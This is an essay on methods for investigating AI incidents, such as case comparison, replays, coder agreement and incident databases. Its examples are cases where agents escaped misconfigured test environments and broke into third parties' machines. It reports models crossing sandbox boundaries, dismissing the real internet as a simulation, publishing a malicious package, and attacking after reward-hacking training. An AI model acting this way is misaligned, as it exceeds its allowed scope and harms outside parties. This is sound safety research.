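| | Early Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outside partner built the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
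| Prompt wrongly said there was no internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt left the scope unstated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Route to the goal failed or was blocked | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Model about as capable as Mythos 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Stopped of its own accord** | No | No | No | Yes |
| What ended the attack | Token budget ran out | Target stopped responding | Session timed out | Model declared the company out of scope |

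Five yes-or-no conditions have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. These four cover only two or three, because the first three conditions are the same in every case.

The result depends on how we code the unclear entry. Anthropic is unsure whether the test's designers intended Mythos 5's solution, which was to publish a software package. If we code the route as blocked, Mythos 5 and the internal research model have identical conditions and opposite outcomes, so the table can't explain why only one of them stopped. If we code it as open, the contradiction disappears, and the shortest formula is that a model stops when it is about as capable as Mythos 5 and its route is blocked.

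That formula covers eight combinations, only one of which has been observed. QCA users call this problem limited diversity, and Ragin advised them to state explicitly what they assume about the empty rows. Here the formula would depend almost entirely on those assumptions. It also has no obvious rationale, and changing one debatable entry would eliminate it.

The method of agreement does no better at explaining why all four models attacked real systems. The incidents share the first three conditions in the table, but in each one the model also worked alone for at least ten hours, without the usual cyber safeguards, on instructions to break into something. Comparing the incidents therefore can't show which of these shared conditions led to the attacks.

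The comparison does show that a model can attack real systems on the internet without calling the internet a simulation. In July Anthropic gave a prominent role to the models' false belief that the real systems they found were simulated. Yet Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real, and none of the early Opus 4.6's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated.

### Lieberson's objection

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson criticized this reasoning in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991). He argued that it works only if causes are deterministic, they don't interact, and the researcher has considered all of them. In one of his examples, two drunk drivers go through an intersection, and only one meets a car coming from the side and hits it. Both drivers were drunk, so the method of difference rules out drunkenness and leaves the other car as the cause.

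Chance can distort these comparisons at least as much. Suppose a loose permission raises the probability of an intrusion from 10% to 30%, and an investigator compares one run that has the permission with one that doesn't. Only 27% of such pairs will have an intrusion with the permission and none without it. In 66%, the two runs will end the same way, which would seem to show that the permission made no difference. In the remaining 7%, the intrusion will occur only in the run without the permission.

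QCA was designed to handle interaction, so that part of the objection applies mainly to Mill's simpler methods. Later versions of QCA also allow for some chance by calculating the share of cases in each row that had the outcome. This helps when a row has twenty cases, but when it has only one, the share is always 0 or 100%.

Comparing cases in a table does not reveal a condition that the table leaves out. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model found signs that others had already been inside the company's application, including an account with "ctf" in its name, the usual abbreviation for a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left these traces. The traces may have made a real company look like part of the game, but few people would have thought to include them in the table before reading the transcript.

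### The model that stopped

Comparing cases by a single outcome can be badly misleading, as the internal research model shows. The model worked on its assigned target as intended until the test environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours, as configured. It then searched for the target and reached the public internet. After testing at length whether what it had found was real, it decided that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It took nearby machines for other competitors' targets, tried several and broke into one. At action 1,238 it recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

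Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had not stopped. In July Anthropic observed that only the most recent of the three models had behaved as the company most wanted. It warned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

That pattern was never strong evidence. The July report covered six runs, four of them by Opus 4.7. If all six were equally likely to end with the model stopping, and exactly one did, there was a one-in-six chance that it would be the newest model's run.

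Anthropic later replayed the moment of recognition and followed each replay for up to ten actions. The model backed off in 5.5% of the replays. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, or made other identifying details look fake, the model never backed off. So recognising a real company mattered, but it was rarely enough to make the model back off.

The 5.5% applies to ten actions, not to the whole run. Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at each point may well stop eventually if those chances are independent. If it had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within another hundred actions. If its decisions are closely correlated, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

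The "stopped" row of the truth table for all four incidents has a problem. Mythos 5 ran out of time, Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens, and Opus 4.7 lost access to its target, so any of them might have stopped later. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they record how long they followed each patient instead of entering "survived". An investigator comparing agents should likewise record how many actions each one took after the first clear sign that its target was real.

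A fair comparison also needs far more runs than any set of incidents will provide. An investigator would need roughly 240 replays of each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between one that stops 5.5% of the time and one that stops 1% of the time.

### Comparison as a source of explanations

The usual reply to Lieberson is that researchers should use comparison to propose explanations, then test them with evidence from within the cases. George and Bennett recommended this combination in their 2005 book. Mahoney had argued in 1999 that some of the best-known comparative work already relied on it. Theda Skocpol's study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions is famous for using Mill's methods, but much of its argument traces how events unfolded in each country.

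This reply is a large concession, because the comparison no longer proves anything by itself. But the division of labour it describes is sensible, and two of Anthropic's incidents show how it can work.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried other permitted routes, then explored its surroundings, found the same way out that the internal research model would later use, and gained administrator access to a third party's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

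In both this case and the internal research model's run, the model lost its target, had no working way to quit, and ended up attacking strangers. The comparison suggests an explanation that is less clear from either case alone. Perhaps an agent that can neither finish its task nor quit will keep widening its search until it hits a real target.

In one test, Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions so that it could end the task with a command if the environment had failed, provided it gave a valid reason, and promised that quitting would carry no penalty. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model discovered that its target was down, the model quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

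This is good support for the explanation, and it also shows that the exit works much better early on, which the comparison couldn't have shown. The edit combined a command, permission to use it and a promise of no penalty, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Opus 4.6 kept trying to quit, so a working command may be what it most lacked. But Anthropic didn't replay that incident, because it had found it late and considered the model too old and too differently trained to be a priority.

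An explanation that fits these two incidents may not fit the others. When Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, it still had its assigned target but had failed to find what it was looking for. A way to quit might have helped there too, though a model that thinks it is making progress has less reason to use one.

### One transcript, several models

Anthropic also replayed three of the incidents with nine models. Each model received the same transcript up to the same point, so only the model varied. This is a far tighter most-similar design than studies of countries or companies have achieved. The table shows the approximate share of replays in which each model held back or backed off. The first three rows cover a single turn just before the original model did something harmful, and the last covers up to ten actions after the internal research model recognised a real company.

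| Transcript and moment | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, committing to its plan | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Opus 4.7, discovering the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |
| Internal research model, turning to nearby machines | About 0% | About 0% | 75% |
| Internal research model, recognising a real company | 5.5% | 0% | 14% |

Anthropic concludes that the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, generally behave better. The exception is Opus 5 on the internal research model's transcript, where it backed off less often than that model had. At the earlier moment in the same transcript, two much older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both held back about 85% of the time, while the internal research model almost never did. But at the moment of recognition, the two older models never backed off.

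This is the kind of interaction Lieberson had in mind. Opus 5 held back every time in one situation and almost never in another, so whether it is safer depends on the transcript. Someone who had replayed only the Mythos 5 incident would have had far too much confidence in Opus 5.

The design also favours the newer models. Anthropic chose the first three moments because the original model had misbehaved immediately afterwards. Choosing moments this way tends to make the original model rank low, and each original model did come last or nearly last on its own transcript. A model may also be more likely to continue its own reasoning than another model's. To correct for this, Anthropic would need some transcripts in which Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 was the original model that misbehaved.

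Running the models from the beginning avoids the problem. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The rate was 21% for Opus 4.6 and 22% for Opus 4.7, so the newest models did better than Mythos 5 but worse than the older Opus models. The older models' rates may be lower simply because less capable models got less far in the exercise. The order was different in simulated coding tasks that a model couldn't complete without crossing a sandbox boundary. Opus 4.6 tried to cross it in 56% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic is wary of ranking its models on these results, which depend on how an automated auditor managed each run.

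Järviniemi and colleagues replayed AISI's incident with seven models. Six of them often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. One of the six was GPT-5.5, which had not attacked anyone in AISI's 100 simulated challenges. The results probably differed because the replay began just as Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, so it tested whether a model would continue an attack already under way, which a model may do even if it would seldom start one.

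Opus 5.5, the seventh model, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. If so, the replay did not isolate the effect of the models' values, because the models also differed in whether they took the same transcript for a test.

Even a perfect replay across models can show only that something about Mythos 5 made it more dangerous, not what, because two models differ in size, training data, rewards and much else. The best evidence about the cause comes from comparing a model with a deliberately altered version of it. Anthropic built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of eight production models, including Opus 4.8, carried it out. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%.

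This makes it quite credible that rewarding models for cheating can lead to such attacks. It also fits OpenAI's account that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's agents attacked for that reason, because the imitation used deliberately easy exploits, and other kinds of training might have the same effect.

### Eighteen incidents and no causal test

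Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 18 incidents, more than anyone discussed so far, but made more modest claims. They asked which of 11 families of criminological theory matched the incidents. One was Robert Merton's strain theory, which holds that people who badly want a goal and can't reach it legitimately will find other means.

Their most useful idea is to rate separately how sure we are that an AI agent did something and how sure we are why. They give an explanation the top rating only when the incident has a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. Across the 16 rows of their table, they rate confidence that an autonomous agent acted as high in 13, but confidence in the explanation as high in only one and low in eight. The one with a high-confidence explanation concerns pricing software that learned to collude in economic experiments, where researchers could vary the conditions.

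The Anthropic incidents show why the ratings should be separate. Between July and September, Anthropic changed its explanation of why its models had attacked real systems, but nobody doubted that they had. A reader who sees only that an incident is "well documented" could easily assume that its cause is well documented too.

One rating per incident is still too coarse. All four Anthropic incidents are rated "medium" for their causes, although Anthropic studied three of them in depth and the Opus 4.6 incident only preliminarily. Some causal claims within each incident are also much firmer than others. The misconfigured network almost certainly let the models reach real systems, but the reason Mythos 5 dismissed the signs that those systems were real is far from certain. Rating each causal claim separately would be better.

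Lemieux and Abouzeid say outright that their comparison is not a most-similar one and does not test causation. They describe it as a set of plausibility probes, Eckstein's term for low-effort preliminary checks on whether a theory deserves a proper test. They are right to be cautious, because their set includes no uneventful cases.

Even as a probe, the study shows how easily a comparison can obscure a case that may not fit. Lemieux and Abouzeid write that in each of their three main groups of incidents, an agent found its permitted route blocked and substituted another. They treat Anthropic's four incidents as one of these groups, but it isn't clear that the route was blocked for Mythos 5, the most serious of the four. They acknowledge that some of AISI's agents went out of bounds despite correct instructions, and they rate strain theory as only a partial fit. They also acknowledge that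 simpler technical explanations, such as training that rewards cheating, explain several of the incidents at least as well.

To test the theory properly, they say, researchers would have to compare solved and unsolved tasks under identical safeguards. ExploitGym has both kinds, but the unsolved tasks are probably harder in many other ways, and agents would spend longer on them, so a difference in behaviour could have several causes. A cleaner test would be to take a task that agents can solve and make it unsolvable in half the runs. Anthropic already alters tasks in this way for its boundary exercises.

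## Checking whether a lesson is reliable and how far it carries

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence from its incidents meant, and about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief, even though they had the same transcripts, models and employer. An outside reader should therefore ask whether another team would have found the same causes, and whether those causes will still matter for the next model or at another laboratory.

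### Knowing how the story ended

Investigators start work knowing the outcome, which makes it seem more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students read an account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff did not tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different one of the outcomes had occurred. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the average was 21% among students told no outcome and 38% among those told the Gurkhas had won.

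In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't know it, or to guess how uninformed students had answered. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability, so asking people to ignore what they know doesn't solve the problem.

Anyone who now reads about the June 27 alert at OpenAI knows what the agents did in July, so the advice to let the run continue looks worse today than it did then, though it may well have been bad. It would help to know how many similar alerts were not followed by an incident. If there were hundreds, the alert was easy to dismiss, and "staff should have noticed" explains very little.

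The severity of the outcome also affects how people judge a decision. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases, using pairs of descriptions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Investigators of AI incidents will probably judge the same decision more harshly after a break-in than after a near miss.

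### How far investigators agree

An investigator's method also affects what the investigation finds. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight were based on the assumption that accidents come from chains of failures that combine. The researchers argued that investigators find the kinds of cause their manual describes, and organisations then fix those. They studied the manuals, not investigations that used them, so they could not say how much a different manual would change the findings. But when they interviewed 22 Swedish investigators for a 2010 paper, they learned that many investigations stopped at causes that already had a remedy available.

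AI investigators rarely have a manual, but they do prefer some methods to others. Anthropic puts most trust in a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but these methods also depend most on the model's honesty. A team that preferred replays might never have reached Anthropic's July explanation, which relied on what the models had written. The wording of a question also affects the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one follow-up question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

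Researchers usually measure agreement by giving several people the same report and the same list of causes. A common list in aviation is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels, from the unsafe act up to the organisation. Its developers have reported good agreement between trained coders. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a version of it in an Australian military air traffic control unit and found low agreement, both between people and when the same person coded the same incidents months later. Coders applied broad categories no more consistently than detailed ones.

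The best figures on agreement between coders of AI incidents come from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, in which Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children. On a random 150 of these, agreement before the coders discussed their differences was 0.73 for the type of harm, 0.67 for the failure mode (the mechanism most directly involved), and 0.58 for whether to flag a plausible worst case that could not be confirmed from the report.

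The last figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose each coder flagged 20% of the 150 incidents. They would agree on 68% by chance, so a kappa of 0.58 means they actually agreed on about 87%. But both coders flagged only 20 of the roughly 40 incidents that at least one of them flagged.

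The other two figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which works on the same principle but starts from disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones. The alpha for failure modes is right at the bottom of that range, and Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on these codes as provisional. Agreement was lowest on distinctions such as improper versus malicious use, which often depends on a person's intentions. The coders worked from finished reports, and investigators who had to choose their own evidence would probably disagree more.

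A strict coding rule can raise agreement between coders without making the answer more useful. Jiao and colleagues recorded only the most direct failure mode for each incident. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They coded this as a "general robustness and reliability failure". But they describe the model's error as ordinary and attribute the severity to the school's procedure, which did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. Two coders who follow the rule will agree on the code, but a reader who sees only that code will try to fix the detector rather than the procedure.

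### Causal analysis by language models

Language models can read far more reports and transcripts than people can. In 2024, Mylius had them infer causes from incident reports, hoping that this would make it practical to combine causal information from many incidents. To check whether such inferences are correct, researchers need failures whose causes they already know.

Several benchmarks now test whether a model can read the record of a failed run, often one in which several agents shared the work, and name the responsible agent and the decisive step. They usually define the decisive step counterfactually, as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. When the first of these benchmarks, Who&When, came out in 2025, the best methods found the exact step in about 26% of runs by automatically generated systems and 9% of runs by hand-built ones (Naagarajan and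 Streif, 2026, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*).

The scores have since risen. The first two rows below are from *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and give its method's scores with whichever of five underlying models did best. The last row is from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

| Failed runs | Number | Average length | Exact step found |
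|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 126 | 9 steps | 52% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 58 | 52 steps | 31% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 156 steps | 24% |

Finding the responsible agent is easier. On LongRCA, Zhang and colleagues' method identified the right role in 51% of runs. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods, which did not include Zhang and colleagues'. Their own method beat the most accurate of the ten by only 1.8 to 3.3%, although it used far less computing.

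More capable models are not clearly better at this. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, Kimi-K3 came first on the hand-built systems and last on the automatically generated ones. But there were only 58 hand-built runs, on which the best model gave 18 correct answers and the worst gave 13. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six large general-purpose models on long runs. The best found the first mistake in 27% of software-engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for this task did better, so the low scores may partly reflect a lack of such training.

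These scores measure agreement with human labels, which are uncertain. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16%, two marked 28% and only one marked 56%. In one kind of disagreement, an expert expected the agents to search the web before writing code, while another thought that starting with code was fine.

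Other teams report better agreement, though on narrower questions. Rahman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.73 on the location of the first mistake, and *TrajAudit* (2026) reports 0.78 on the earliest decisive error in failed coding runs. Rahman and colleagues defined a mistake precisely and told annotators to judge each step on what the agent knew at the time, which Fischhoff's results suggest is hard for anyone who knows how the run ended. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no such guidance. Agreement was weaker on why the agent went wrong than on where. When two models from the same developer classified the mistakes that people had located, their kappa was 0.66 for ten broad families and only 0.30 for the detailed categories.

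Some labels are also correct only by convention. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents, most of which failed by giving up. An agent that gives up may never take a step that makes success impossible, so the label marks the step where it stopped. On the data they examined, a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time. When they checked the customer-service failures by replay, only 66 of 596 had a verifiable decisive step, and on those the rule did little better than chance. Investigators who look for the decisive step assume that there is one, but many failures may not have one.

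*Who&When Pro* avoids this problem by creating failures. Its researchers replayed the start of a successful run, injected one error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed. The resulting 12,326 labels have a much stronger causal basis, though an injected error may be easier to spot than one the agent makes on its own.

A model's causal analysis is therefore best treated as a shortlist of steps for the investigator to test. A different model is a better check on that shortlist than another run of the same model. In and colleagues found that models disagreed with one another much more than a single model disagreed with itself, and that combining models from different developers brought the results closer to the experts' rankings. *TrajAudit*'s annotators tested the labelled step causally by correcting it and resuming the run. Pakhomov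 and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should have evidence of this kind, or come from a method validated against such evidence. That seems right for claims that will decide what a laboratory fixes, but it would be a demanding standard for every suggestion in a report.

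### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Before examining the evidence, investigators can write down what each explanation predicts and what finding would make them abandon it. The best evidence that this helps comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of incident investigations.

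One recent study of agents did use a rule of this kind. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed a benchmark in which hidden malicious instructions reach an agent through various channels. Responses from online services carried 85% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the instructions in 85% of the labelled tasks, so the figure reflected how the benchmark was built and was not evidence that this channel is especially dangerous. Before calculating any results, the researchers had decided not to rank the channels if merging similar ones left fewer than three kinds. Only two were left, so they reported that the data could not support a ranking.

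For an incident, such a statement might read: "We think Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated. If adding signs that the internet is real does not change how often it attacks, we will drop this explanation." Including this statement would have made Anthropic's July account easier to correct, and perhaps harder to publish.

A second team can defend a rival explanation. Simply considering alternatives has some benefit, as Arkes and colleagues (1988) found less hindsight bias among neuropsychologists who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis. But the second team should probably believe the explanation it defends, since Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that sincere dissent improved a group's thinking more than playing devil's advocate did. METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents is the closest example so far, although METR does not have to argue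 for any particular explanation.

Agreement between two teams is weak evidence if both rely on the same flawed material. In a software example, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but when tools were set to fail 20% of the time, they behaved differently from the original run in 20 of the 24 states. The saved files left out the position in a sequence of random numbers, so every copy had the same omission. Only a comparison with the original run revealed the problem. Similarly, two teams that receive the same selected transcripts may agree because of how those transcripts were selected.

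Blind coding means hiding information that could sway whoever judges the evidence. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints they had each declared a match years before, but told them the prints came from a notorious false match. Four of the five no longer called them a match. The sample is tiny, but each expert was judging the same prints as before. Automated judges have a similar weakness. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's justifications. An investigator could cut each transcript off at the decision point, mix in some uneventful runs, and ask a colleague to pick out the ones that went wrong. If the colleague can't, the supposed warning signs were probably visible only in hindsight.

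Publishing transcripts, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, lets outsiders look for mistakes. There is little evidence yet of how much this helps. Anthropic's own researchers made the main correction to its July account before the transcript was public.

### What has to be shared for a lesson to carry over

A correct explanation of one incident may not apply to the next system. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss a nutrition programme that reduced malnutrition among children in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, partly by teaching mothers about food. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so the advice went to someone who couldn't act on it. Teaching mothers worked in Tamil Nadu only in combination with other conditions, which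 Cartwright and Hardie call support factors. A lesson carries over if the new setting has the same mechanism and support factors.

Checking whether a lesson applies to a new system is circular if it requires knowing exactly how that system works, because an investigator who knew that would not need the lesson. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel proposes avoiding this by tracing the mechanism in the system that is easier to study, then comparing the two systems only at the steps where they are likely to differ.

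Two of Anthropic's incidents suggested that if an agent can neither finish its task nor quit, it will keep widening its search until it reaches a real target. The comparison for that lesson might look like this.

| Step in the mechanism | Evidence from the two incidents | What to check in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot finish | Both agents lost their target | Can a task become impossible partway through? |
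| It cannot stop | Neither had a working way to quit | Does the quit command work, and does training or scoring penalise its use? |
| It can reach other systems | Both found the same unintended route out | Which networks can it actually reach? |
| It treats what it finds as a target | Both took strangers' machines for part of the exercise | How often does this model do so in tests? |

An engineer can check most of the first three rows in an afternoon. The last row is the hardest to check and the most likely to differ between models.

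Ezell and colleagues' categories help predict how widely a lesson will apply. System factors, such as training, can cause a whole class of incidents, but the next model may not share them. Contextual factors, such as an open network, can affect any model in that environment. The Anthropic incidents illustrate the role of contextual factors, since four models with different training all got out through environments that one partner had misconfigured.

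Scope conditions are the circumstances in which a report claims a lesson holds, and the report should state them alongside the lesson. "Agents need a way to quit" has none. A more honest version would be: "In replays of one transcript, an internal research model that had lost its target quit within four turns when it had a working quit command and a promise of no penalty. It quit less reliably when we offered these later. We have not tested other models or tasks outside security." Readers can tell from this version whether the lesson covers their own system.

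### Anthropic's rebuilt scenarios

Anthropic's simulated scenarios also test how widely its findings apply. The security exercise could not be solved within its stated scope. "Severe harm" meant acts such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. The table lists those results alongside those from the sandbox tests and the imitation of the Hugging Face attack.

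| Model | Severe harm in security exercise | Tried to cross sandbox boundary | Attacked simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5's recklessness carried over from the real incident to a new security exercise and to software work unrelated to hacking, but not to the Hugging Face scenario. In that scenario, models were told that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count. This may have removed the incentive, but Anthropic did not test it. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst of its production models in all the replications, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the sandbox boundary more often. The lesson that Mythos 5 is the most reckless model is therefore limited to security exercises.

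The 82% figure is also relevant to Anthropic's suggestion in July that stating the scope clearly would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The rebuilt exercise did state the scope, and Mythos 5 usually did serious harm anyway. But the AI auditor was trying to draw out misconduct, so a model might behave better in an ordinary exercise with a clear scope.

Anthropic's main doubt is about the simulation. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while saying that both were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only when they said that the environment was fake. That conclusion was sound, because a language model wrote the auditor's "human" messages.

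This doubt is less serious for Mythos 5, because during the incident it decided that the real internet was a simulation and went on to attack, which matches the result of the rebuilt exercise. We have no such incident for the newer models. Their 31% and 33% overstate the danger if they call an environment fake only when it is, but could be about right if they would also mistake the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic found that the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion. These findings are encouraging, but they also come from simulations.

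### How long a lesson lasts

A lesson about a particular model can go out of date within months, which was one reason Anthropic studied the Opus 4.6 incident less closely than the others. Anthropic has also fixed or removed many of the flawed training tasks in which Mythos 5 excused bad behaviour, so even a perfect account of how those tasks affected Mythos 5 might be of little use for understanding its successors.

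A laboratory can keep a lesson useful for longer by turning it into a test. Anthropic now runs its rebuilt scenarios on every model before release, so it measures whether the lesson still holds instead of assuming that it does. The test will also become less useful over time, because models may learn to recognise it and a later failure may have a different cause.

Lessons about organisations may last longer. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 devoted a chapter of its report to parallels with Challenger, lost 17 years earlier. Challenger was lost because a seal failed and Columbia because a piece of foam struck its wing, but in both cases managers had grown used to a known fault because earlier flights had survived it. OpenAI's decision to let a run continue after the June 27 alert might have had a similar cause, though its reasons are not public. If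 so, replacing the model would not remove that cause.

Organisational lessons are often the vaguest, and hindsight makes them easy to find after any disaster. They can also be hard to classify. The coders working with Jiao and colleagues had some of their lowest agreement when distinguishing a failure to comply with governance rules from a breach of the norms of a particular setting. A lesson such as "improve the safety culture" will never go out of date, partly because nobody could show that it was wrong. A lesson about procedure is easier to test. For example, OpenAI could check its new rule on pausing runs after severe alerts by staging an alert every few months, with whatever model it is then using, and timing how long the run takes to stop.

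## Building incident databases that support causal analysis

An investigator comparing a new incident with older ones depends on what others recorded at the time. The public record of AI incidents consists mostly of news stories, which are good for finding cases but seldom contain the evidence needed to trace a cause.

### What the public collections hold

The AI Incident Database is one of the largest collections, and researchers often use it. Anyone can submit a public report of an incident, usually a news story, and editors decide whether to accept it. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). By November it held 1,256 incidents and 6,163 reports (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*). Its entry numbers passed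 1,600 during 2026.

The number of recorded incidents rose by 31% in those eight months, but the total depends partly on how active a few volunteers are. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had sent in only one. The most active were current or former editors. The rise therefore doesn't mean that AI did 31% more harm.

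The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works in much the same way and held hundreds of incidents in 2025. The OECD's monitor uses software to collect and classify news stories as they appear, so its totals depend partly on whether the software correctly groups stories about the same event. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies entries from the AI Incident Database instead of collecting its own, so finding the same pattern in both is not independent confirmation.

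The MIT tracker sorts incidents by cause, but only broadly. Sidhu and colleagues explain that its causal scheme covers the entity responsible, whether the act was intentional, and the timing. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the label might be "AI, intentional, before deployment". This label would help someone find similar cases, but it fits every explanation of why the agents attacked.

### Why news reports seldom reveal causes

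The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as their model and hoped that developers would learn from one another's failures. Richards and colleagues accept critics' argument that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to do so. Reporters can't see the logs, and they may not know which version of a model was running. Since 2023 the editors have tried to fill the gap by tagging official responses from the companies involved, but by March 2025 only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

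In a 2022 study of the 2018 Uber crash, Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the organisation's culture. Richards and colleagues point out that he could draw on published reports by official investigators, which most AI incidents don't have.

Incidents with good records are an unrepresentative sample. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do. An analyst who studies only well-documented incidents will therefore learn much more about failures that hurt companies than about failures that hurt individuals, such as one that costs someone a benefit payment.

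De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues warn that the database mostly captures newsworthy harms, with a focus on the United States. They found almost no workplace incidents in which an AI system was too polite, but they do not conclude that excessive politeness is harmless. The harm may take time to appear, and newspapers may not report it when it does.

Incident counts are unreliable too, because an entry can cover one event or many. One entry from September 2026 covers 53 instances in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, on the Hugging Face intrusion, includes a news story about AISI's security tests, which were a separate incident at a different organisation.

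The database also groups "variants", which it defines as similar incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first incident reported. This keeps the list short, but someone has to decide that two incidents have the same causes, often before anyone has investigated either. If that decision is wrong, the shared entry can hide a difference that might have revealed the cause.

### Attempts to record causes

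In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022), researchers connected with the database, proposed labelling each incident with the AI system's goals, the methods behind it and the technical causes of its failure. Annotators mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they are less sure. They also link each label to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning.

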